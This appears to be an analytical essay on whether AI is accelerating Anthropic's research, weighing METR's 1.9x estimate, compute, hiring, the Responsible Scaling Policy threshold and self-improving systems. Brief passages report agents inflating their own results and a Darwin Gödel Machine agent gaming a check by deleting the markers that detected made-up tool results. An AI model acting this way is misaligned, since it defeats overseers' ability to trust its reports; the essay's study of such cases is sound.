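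Claude Mythos Preview may have been a jump of this kind. Before METR assessed the model, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well, but a jump alone did not. So the scores may show a real acceleration, but by a factor smaller than 1.9.

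### Is Anthropic really moving twice as fast?

METR's estimate relies partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Zvi concedes that, using public models alone, one could argue for a step at Mythos and no other change in the rate.

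Including unreleased models makes sense, since the question is how fast Anthropic can improve its models, whether or not it sells them. But the dates have to be comparable. If an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, three months before release, a gain that took 12 months would appear to have taken nine, inflating the slope by a third. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and took each pair to be versions of one pre-trained model. If so, METR has fewer independent data points than its graph seems to show.

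The period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which METR lists as one reason its estimate could be too high. Naam says that much of the acceleration in the public record was Anthropic catching up with the best models from other companies. Todd's figures fit this. Mythos Preview was about six months of progress in two months compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but roughly on the industry's trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale. With other companies' models included, the estimate is 1.4, which also suggests that the industry as a whole sped up less than Anthropic did.

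A company can't keep catching up once it is in front, though. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that the three unreleased models are better than anything the public has seen. If they are also better than rivals' unreleased models, Anthropic's latest gains need another explanation.

AECI also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, which is the kind of work at which models improve most easily. Suppose half of what matters is checkable work that improves 1.9 times as fast as before, and the other half improves at the old rate. The average acceleration is then

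$$\frac{1.9+1}{2}=1.45$$

METR accepts that this focus could make its estimate too high. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including evidence that some growth rates have risen further and that AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world effects.

### What could have caused it?

Anthropic uses far more computing power than it did in 2024, but that alone doesn't explain a steeper line. As a rough model, let C be the computing power used to train a model and E the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how much performance a company gets from each unit of computing power. The index then rises with the logarithm of their product:

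$$\text{index}\approx a+b\log(C\times E)$$

If C triples every year, it adds the same number of points every year, and those points are already part of the old slope. C can make the line steeper only by growing faster. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, though the public can't check the figures. If C had supplied half of the old slope, everything else would have had to rise from 0.5 to 1.4 times that slope, a 2.8-fold increase, for the total to reach 1.9.

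The same reasoning applies to staff. If a company's research team always grows by the same proportion each year, its old slope already reflects that growth, so hiring could explain the acceleration only if the team started growing faster. METR had the headcount data to check this, but the public doesn't. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. That is convincing for a single breakthrough, which would raise scores once and then leave the line at its old slope, but less so for a steady series of small advances. One of the researchers METR quotes favoured another explanation, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers know only that it wasn't AI.

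METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. An acceleration of 1.9 means that progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old rate, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain, and most of the reasoning behind it is redacted. In interviews, staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. CNA reports METR's view that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

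The timing makes the 80% figure harder to accept. The line steepened in October 2025, when AI was helping Anthropic's staff much less than it did later, judging by how much code they produced. Better tools also take months to affect a finished model, because researchers have to learn to use them and training takes time. METR therefore thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If so, AI must have become the main cause at about the time the others were fading, with no visible dip in between, which is possible but would be a convenient coincidence.

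Staff polls are poor evidence on this point. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as without AI. The Indian Express notes that this is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's wider survey of technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

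#### Computing power for experiments

METR's statement about computing power concerns training. Companies also use computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this could account for a lot of what METR credits to AI. He starts from a fuller version of Greenblatt's rule, in which L is research labour, including work done by AI, and R is the computing power available for research:

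$$\text{rate of software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\times R^{0.45}$$

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test. A sensible company would then also give them about K times as much computing power. Software progress becomes K times as fast, with labour responsible for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and computing power for 45%. If the two together explain METR's 80%, AI's own share is

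$$0.55\times 80\%=44\%$$

The formula also helps explain the size of the acceleration. If training compute supplied half of the old slope, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before to explain METR's estimate. An uplift of 2.8, near the top of the plausible range for Anthropic's researchers in spring 2026, would by itself less than double the speed of software progress. But if Anthropic had also given its researchers 2.8 times as much computing power for experiments as they would otherwise have had, the formula gives the full 2.8-fold speedup. Without the extra computing power, the uplift would have to be about 6.5. The assumption of one half is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that plausible productivity gains probably can't explain METR's estimate without an increase in some other input.

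Tadepalli's split depends on how much computing power Anthropic moved to research. If AI made its researchers three times as productive but they got only 1.4 times as much computing power, the formula would give AI 80% of the credit. Tadepalli thinks a company would move far more computing power to research than that. Anthropic hasn't published how it divides its computing power, so outsiders can't check. Naam reports that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave AI's share open.

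Some of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made the code for them easier to write, the extra computing power was partly an effect of AI. But AI wouldn't have produced the same acceleration without the extra computing power.

### The 2x threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when two things are true:

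1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez says that by this point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

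Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

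Anthropic gave an estimate of at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi, and then 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. In early November, it wrote in the filing for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

She may be right, but the policy compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR's 1.9 uses the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If Anthropic improved its models unusually fast for part of that time, its acceleration by the policy's standard is lower than 1.9. The policy also covers overall capabilities, not only well-specified tasks. But Anthropic can meet the first condition if it expects a doubling but hasn't yet observed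 one, and the second requires only a plausible cause.

Estimates range from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement could identify the month in which Anthropic crossed the threshold of 2, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. It would be safer for Anthropic to have its security measures ready well before its central estimate reaches the threshold.

### OpenAI and the rest of the industry

The industry as a whole shows much less sign of a recent acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates a version of the index for its own models, and iXBT reports that they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the best models overall. Measuring OpenAI's own acceleration would require its rate before August 2025. Anthropic's 29 points a year isn't directly comparable with either figure,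 because AECI uses different benchmarks. Todd also says that Anthropic set AECI's scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A company can improve quickly without affecting the industry's top score. Suppose the top score rises 14 points a year, and a company eight points behind improves by 29 points a year. That company needs a little over six months to catch up, and until then its progress doesn't affect the top score. If it keeps its best models private, its progress takes even longer to affect the top public score.

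OpenAI's modest figure is still awkward for the view that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, because OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. The best reply is that they began to do so only recently. Before June 2026, their agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. If OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year for the first ten months after August 2025 and 21 for the next five, the average would be

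$$\frac{10\times 14+5\times 21}{15}\approx 16.3$$

An acceleration of 1.5 since June could therefore be hidden in the 16.4. OpenAI also restricted work on Astra in August, which may have slowed its progress. In September, OpenAI said that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

OpenAI has published another measure, which does show a recent change. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that companies report the log-perplexity of their models after pre-training. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token in text it hadn't seen. Lower is better. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the figure differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3,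 and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

These results are limited evidence of acceleration. Log-perplexity leaves out post-training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Changes in how a company splits text into tokens can affect the result, and OpenAI admits that it had little text left for the test. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from bigger pre-training runs, so it is weak evidence about AI's role.

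Naam objects more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving at real research. Using data published by the companies, he estimates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. For agents at OpenAI, the figure is 16 minutes, after he adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capabilities indices are much longer, at about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times). He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

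An agent can be much worse at real work than at benchmarks and still be improving faster than before, so the gap between nine minutes and six hours isn't direct evidence about acceleration. The slow growth is more relevant, but four months is a short time, and researchers may have been giving agents harder tasks. Over the longer period from March to October, OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks of four to eight hours.

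METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks, so its estimate and Naam's data could both be right. Anthropic's models might improve twice as fast on benchmarks while getting better at messy research more slowly. In that case, AI would contribute less to further acceleration than the benchmark scores suggest, because much of the work Anthropic's staff need help with is messy research.

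## How fast would AI advance if researchers worked without AI?

Suppose Anthropic had switched off its agents at the end of October 2026 but kept its staff, chips and data. METR's estimates (1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI causing about 80% of the increase) are enough for a rough guess at how fast its models would have improved from then on. AI's part of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the old pace, so without it Anthropic would move at

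$$\frac{1.9-0.72}{1.9}=\frac{1.18}{1.9}\approx 62\%$$

of its current speed. A year's progress would take about 19 months. That is still slightly faster than in the earlier period, when the company went from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Both inputs are very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3, and if Tadepalli's argument about computing power for experiments is right, AI's own share would fall to 44%. The table shows the speed that would remain in each case.

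| AI's share of the increase | Acceleration of 1.3 | Acceleration of 1.9 | Acceleration of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 90% | 79% | 71% |
| 80% | 82% | 62% | 47% |
| 100% | 77% | 53% | 33% |

The biggest problem with the calculation is that Anthropic's staff already had chatbots, and later Claude Code, in the earlier period. Subtracting AI's part of the increase therefore gives their speed with the AI tools of those years, and nobody has measured how much those tools had already sped up their work. If AI had already made progress 10% faster, fully unaided work would run at about 57% of today's speed instead of 62%, and if it had made progress 25% faster, at 52%.

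The calculation also assumes that the effects of each cause of the acceleration are additive. If they multiply instead, the causes other than AI account for a factor of 1.9^0.2 ≈ 1.14, and progress without AI would run at about 60% of the accelerated pace, so this assumption hardly matters. A larger limitation is that METR's estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks.

Companies could easily tolerate a drop to 62% if they all accepted it. If only one company gave up its agents, it would fall behind a rival that had been equally fast by 0.38 of a year's progress every year, and would lose a six-month lead in about 16 months.

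### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount for three months of frontier coding agents. iXBT reports that 101 members of the research organisation responded.

These answers imply a level of uplift. If a team of ten would be equally happy to lose its agents or four of its members, then six people with agents must get as much done as ten without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about computing power takes one more step. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, an uplift of K makes up for losing 30% of the computing power if

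$$K^{0.55}\times 0.7^{0.45}=1$$

which gives K ≈ 1.3.

Both figures are far below the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in their Slack polls. Someone who really produced 12 times as much with AI should prefer losing 11 of 12 colleagues to losing her AI agents. The companies and questions differ, but I doubt that explains such a large gap. People seem to give much lower estimates when the question makes them imagine losing something they need.

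I wouldn't put much weight on 1.3 or 1.7 either. OpenAI asked about frontier agents, and respondents may have assumed they would keep older ones, which would make AI as a whole worth more than their answers suggest. They may also have assumed the four weakest members of the team would leave, which would make the agents worth less.

Three months is also short enough that a team can postpone some work until its agents return, which a team that has lost them for good can't do. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, mentions a researcher in the GPT-4 era who put off all coding and did other work when ChatGPT went down for six hours.

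Answers to such questions also depend on what people have read. In METR's survey of technical workers, METR staff reported the smallest gains in value from AI of any subgroup. METR suspects this is because they knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the uplift is 4, Anthropic should be indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff have no AI but do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much. This comparison is cleaner than one with a larger staff, because people on a larger team spend more of their time coordinating.

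OpenAI could get better evidence by actually letting teams exchange their agent budgets for chips to run experiments on, and counting how many do.

### More chips, more people and harder ideas

Without AI labour, progress would still come from bigger training runs and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) covers the years from 2010, and for most of that time no model could write a useful program. Companies increased training compute by buying more and better chips and running them for longer, and they could keep doing so without AI agents for as long as they had the money.

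Unaided researchers also found better algorithms. According to one estimate, the best methods of 2023 needed 22,000 times less computing power than those of 2012 to train an equally good model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to specific innovations. When they removed important innovations from small models one by one, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Including other innovations from the literature brought the total to under 100.

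Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, with transformers, and the size of that gain depends on the size of the model. Suppose error falls in proportion to C^−α with the old design and C^−β with the new one, where C is computing power measured from the point at which the two are equally good. To match the new design, the old one needs

$$C^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

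times as much computing power. If β is 20% larger than α (a number I chose for illustration), the new design saves a factor of 4 when C is a thousand and a factor of 63 when C is a billion. Nobody has to have another idea in between. With scale effects included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930.

This mostly helps researchers working without AI, because part of what looks like algorithmic progress would continue as long as their computing power grew. But if the supply of chips stalled, they would lose those gains as well as the larger training runs. They also couldn't rely on small experiments to find the most important ideas, since an idea like the transformer shows much less benefit in a small model.

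Ideas also tend to get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues write the growth rate of a technology as

$$\text{growth rate}=\text{research productivity}\times\text{number of researchers}$$

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace took more and more researchers. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, a company whose researchers worked without AI would have to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace.

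METR has tried to estimate how much human work it takes to speed up AI training, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, per 1% of speedup, and the contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. The total speedup is 33-fold, equivalent to about 350 successive 1% improvements, which at 16 hours each comes to 5,600 hours, or just under three person-years.

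Sixteen hours is remarkably little time, though METR calls the figure very uncertain and some contributors may have had AI help. A training run in the contest also takes minutes, whereas a frontier company may wait weeks to learn whether an idea works.

METR then let six models work on the contest alone, with up to $10,000 each. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, which people could have done for under $4,000 at METR's rate. So the contest would have made almost as much progress without agents that work alone, at least before the latest models came out. Agents that help a person may contribute much more.

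### 118 years of research

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the best-known estimates of how long people would need to advance AI without its help. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The estimates start when a company has an AI system that codes better than its best engineer, and they cover how long each further step would take if people did all the research themselves.

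| Next system to build | Median time | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An AI as good as the best human AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 1.5 to 10 years |
| An AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| Superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |

The medians add up to 118 years, although a sum of medians isn't necessarily the median of the total. With AI doing a growing share of the research, the median for the whole process is about one year.

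They got the 4 years by imagining what the coding system might lack. If it only needs new practice environments that take no more computing power to run, they guess that people would take about two years to build them. If training would need much more computing power, or if there is a scientific problem to solve, they guess about five years. They expect a scientific problem to take years, not decades, based partly on the time it took to get from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games from about two hours of play. That took about six years, though they put it at about a decade.

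The 19 years comes from a formula. They assume that each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI researchers by a fixed factor. In their central case, it takes 10 years of research at the 2025 level to match a company's median researcher and 5 more to match its best, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. They define the next step as twice as large, which means the total has to grow by 1.5² = 2.25:

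$$15\times 2.25-15\approx 19$$

The answer is very sensitive to the assumption that matching the best researcher takes 5 years. If it took 10 years instead, the total would have to double to 20 years and then quadruple to 80, so the next step would take 80 − 20 = 60 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies that doubling all research so far makes AI about 16 times as useful for research. They cite Tom Davidson, who also models AI progress. His estimates are lower, working out to 4 times and, more recently, about 2.3 times. With those estimates, the same formula gives about 90 and 520 years, respectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mostly measures how much cheaper it gets to match old models, which leaves out abilities that the old methods could not have reached at any price. Three professional forecasters they consulted gave a shorter combined estimate for the step,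 11.5 years.

I wouldn't read the last row of the table as a forecast. Its interval runs from 2.4 to a million years mainly because a very uncertain number goes into an exponent, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

The 118-year estimate also assumes that companies hire no more researchers and buy no more chips. This is reasonable for isolating progress in software, but real companies would do both. If the number of researchers grew by 20% a year and each new one helped as much as the last, they would complete 118 years' worth of research in about 17 years, by which time there would be 22 times as many of them. New researchers would actually help less than that because they duplicate each other's work, but they would also have far better computers.

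AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point. If AI helps less, people lose less by working without it. METR's findings at Anthropic, however, suggest that AI helps more. thezvi notes that a doubling of the pace by October 2026 is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

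### Code that people didn't write

The 62% figure assumes that researchers could immediately return to working as they did before. Without AI, researchers at Anthropic would have to read, fix and extend by hand a great deal of code that Claude wrote. In the first six months of 2026, each engineer there added, on average, about as much code as they would have in three and a half years at the old pace.

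Without AI, researchers would have to go back to choosing methods as well as writing code. Anthropic says that its engineers still give Claude the goal but no longer need to give it the method. Someone who has only been setting goals may not know why the program stores its data in one format and not another, and could no longer ask the agent that made the choice.

Some people may be out of practice at working without AI, or may never have learned how. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant then scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. This was a single short session, so it is weak evidence about engineers with ten years' experience, but the result is a concern for a company that has hired many people since 2025.

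Still, I think a return to working without AI is practical. If the sceptics are right that much of the new code has little value, the staff could delete a lot of it. They could rewrite the parts that training depends on, and they would know what those parts had to do, as chip designers would if they had to recreate their software. They would also stop spending time checking agents' work, which can look finished and still need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). But jobs such as trying out an experimental tool, which agents have cut from several days to one, would take several days again.

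I would guess that the pace would fall well below 62% for the first few months and then recover. A company could test this by having one team work without agents for a quarter on code that agents wrote.

### Without any trained model

The discussion so far has covered only AI as a worker. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, researchers can't ask a model for ideas or code, but they can still use models in a "static role", such as generating training text or acting as teachers for distillation. Similarly, a company that withdrew its AI agents would still have its data filters and graders.

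A ban on every trained model would also remove those, and the 62% doesn't measure the effect of losing them. Developers would have to select text with written rules and human votes, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. They could still pay people to write example answers, but the ban would also cover reward models, so reinforcement learning would be limited to answers that a person or an ordinary program can score. I expect the resulting systems would do relatively well at mathematics and programming, where ordinary programs can do much of the scoring, and worse at advice and essays.

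Researchers working without AI would also have trouble collecting training text. The web now contains a large amount of writing by language models, and the obvious way to detect it is with another trained model. A team that wanted no help from earlier models would have to use only pages collected before about 2020 and do without most of what people have written since.

Nobody has tried to build a current frontier model without AI assistance, so the speed hasn't been measured. Bigger computers would still help, but developers would have less training text and poorer feedback. Hiring more programmers could replace at least some of the work that AI agents do, but it would do little about the lack of text or the poorer feedback.

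## What would it take for AI to do all of AI research?

If a company withdrew its people instead of its AI agents, the agents could keep writing code, watching training runs and testing small ideas. But they would soon have to decide what the next model should be, and nobody has shown that AI can do that well.

Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas and, at the top, strategy. Strategy includes setting directions and priorities and coordinating many projects at once. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or for strategy. Epoch AI's InnovationEval has since tested agents on coming up with ideas, and they did badly, but there still seems to be no good test of strategy. Outsiders might therefore get little warning before AI can do all of AI research, because it could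 show few signs of mastering strategy until shortly before then.

Strategy, such as the plan for a full-scale training run, is hard to test. The agents in Anthropic's August study could try about 150 methods per problem because each attempt took half an hour. A full-scale run occupies a data centre for months, so whoever plans it can't try many plans and finds out only afterwards whether the chosen one was good.

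AI would also have to work reliably on tasks that take a person several months, including those with vague instructions and no clear test of success. And it would have to learn on the job. A researcher who has spent five years at a company remembers which approaches failed and why, while an agent begins each task with what it got from training and its instructions.

Something also has to check the work, and agents have already made their own results look better than they were. If AI does the checking too, small failures could build up from one generation of models to the next. Clark gives the example of a safety technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation:

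$$0.999^{50}\approx 95\%\qquad 0.999^{500}\approx 61\%$$

This assumes that nothing repairs the damage, though a good check would repair some of it. But a checker built on the same model as the worker may miss the same mistakes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as people's for the same money. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers because regulators require it or because organisations change slowly.

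### 129 detours

Anthropic has published the most direct test of research judgment. Its staff went through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. They picked 129 moments when the researcher took a step that sent the session off course before it recovered. They showed several Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's step.

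The judge preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the step from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With only 129 moments, either figure could easily be off by eight points by chance, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The company chose these moments because the researcher's step could have been better. Suppose two equally good researchers each independently pick a good step 70% of the time. When either one picks a bad step, the other does better 70% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration without mentioning how Anthropic chose the moments.

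Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the model's step only about 20% of the time. If a share q of a researcher's steps are detours, the model's step would be better in a share

$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)$$

of all cases. If one step in ten is a detour, that is 24%. The model would come out ahead more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's steps were detours. Then again, a model that suggested the same strong step as the researcher wouldn't count as better, so the 20% partly reflects agreement.

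The second set of moments was a check on the judge, and it rules out a judge that always prefers Claude. It doesn't fix the problem of hindsight. The judge knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's step, and an untested idea can look better than it is. A fairer test would let the researcher and the model each continue from the same point, then compare where they end up.

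Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a series of small decisions about what to do next, which seems right for finding out why a training run crashed. But a researcher can make each of those decisions well and still be working on a question that wasn't worth asking. People still seem to make most of the larger choices, such as which questions to pursue, and they came up with all the central ideas that OpenAI's pre-training researchers named for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic suspects that AI systems may learn research taste, just as they learned to explain jokes after being bad at it for a while. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence for that, since each model was tested on the same moments.

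### Systems that change themselves

Several systems already improve parts of themselves, though people still choose the goal, the test and most of the design. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts such systems by what they can change: the weights, the training data, the objective, the network's architecture or the rest of the code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. Full recursive self-improvement would change all five, and Weston and Foerster consider it theoretical so far.

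The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the purest version of self-improving AI, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are hopelessly difficult for realistic programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, relies on tests instead. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and ordinary code that supplies the model's tools and instructions. The agent edits that code to produce a new agent, which the system scores on programming problems. Agents that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks its next starting point. The archive keeps mediocre agents too, because later changes may build on them. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original.

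An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself, so each improvement could lead to more. But the language model and the rules for scoring and selecting agents stayed the same throughout. When the researchers used the system to stop an agent from making up the results of tools it hadn't run, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results.

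In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its own weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves unchanged. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and an environment for running code. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change itself.

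The model's main weakness was that it often reasoned until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. In one session, it compared its internal activity on 20 answers that had finished and 20 that hadn't, then slightly weakened the difference in one layer. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In the most successful session, it raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy reached 63.8%.

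The model finished more answers after that edit, so the edit may have only helped it finish, without making it any better at mathematics. A similar experiment at MIT supports this reading. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, which stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly and so raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. GPT-6 Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

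Fan and colleagues report eight consecutive sessions in which a model edited itself, each starting from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions, and the edits it submitted in the other three gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Fan and colleagues write that the model only got better over the eight sessions, but if the sessions were independent, three different gains would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The experiment shows a model making single improvements to itself, but it doesn't show whether an improved model would be better at making the next improvement.

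The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of the copy's weights with noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The model found the damage and raised the score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged copy. The score would have reached 55.0% with only the model's change to the damaged part, but the model also altered 19 undamaged parts.

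Three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times, which produced its article with an automated newsroom, had found no independent replication by 26 November. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many systems of this kind and concludes that some can keep useful changes and even get better at making them in limited settings, but that none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

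### When does the loop speed itself up?

Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A model from the economics of growth makes the condition exact. Let S be the level of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it:

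$$\frac{dS}{dt}=E^{a}\,S^{1-b}$$

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b = 0, constant effort improves the software by the same percentage every year. If b = 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

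Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software. With units chosen so that E = S, the growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=S^{a-b}$$

It rises with S only if a is greater than b. Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table uses b = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of one year.

| a | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
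|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 123% as long | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With a = 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, so it has to break down before then, because something would run out.

If a = 0.7, progress eventually slows down even when AI does all the research, but it could still be alarmingly fast at first. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would initially be 10^0.7 ≈ 5 times as fast, and a company could get several years' worth of improvements before the slowdown mattered much.

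### How strong is the loop now?

In practice, research effort probably won't rise in exact proportion to the quality of the software. If software that is 1% better raises effort by m%, the loop speeds up by itself when

$$\frac{a}{b}\times m>1$$

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated each part. They estimated a/b by comparing the yearly improvement in AI algorithms with the yearly growth in research inputs. Each was roughly threefold, so a/b is about 1.

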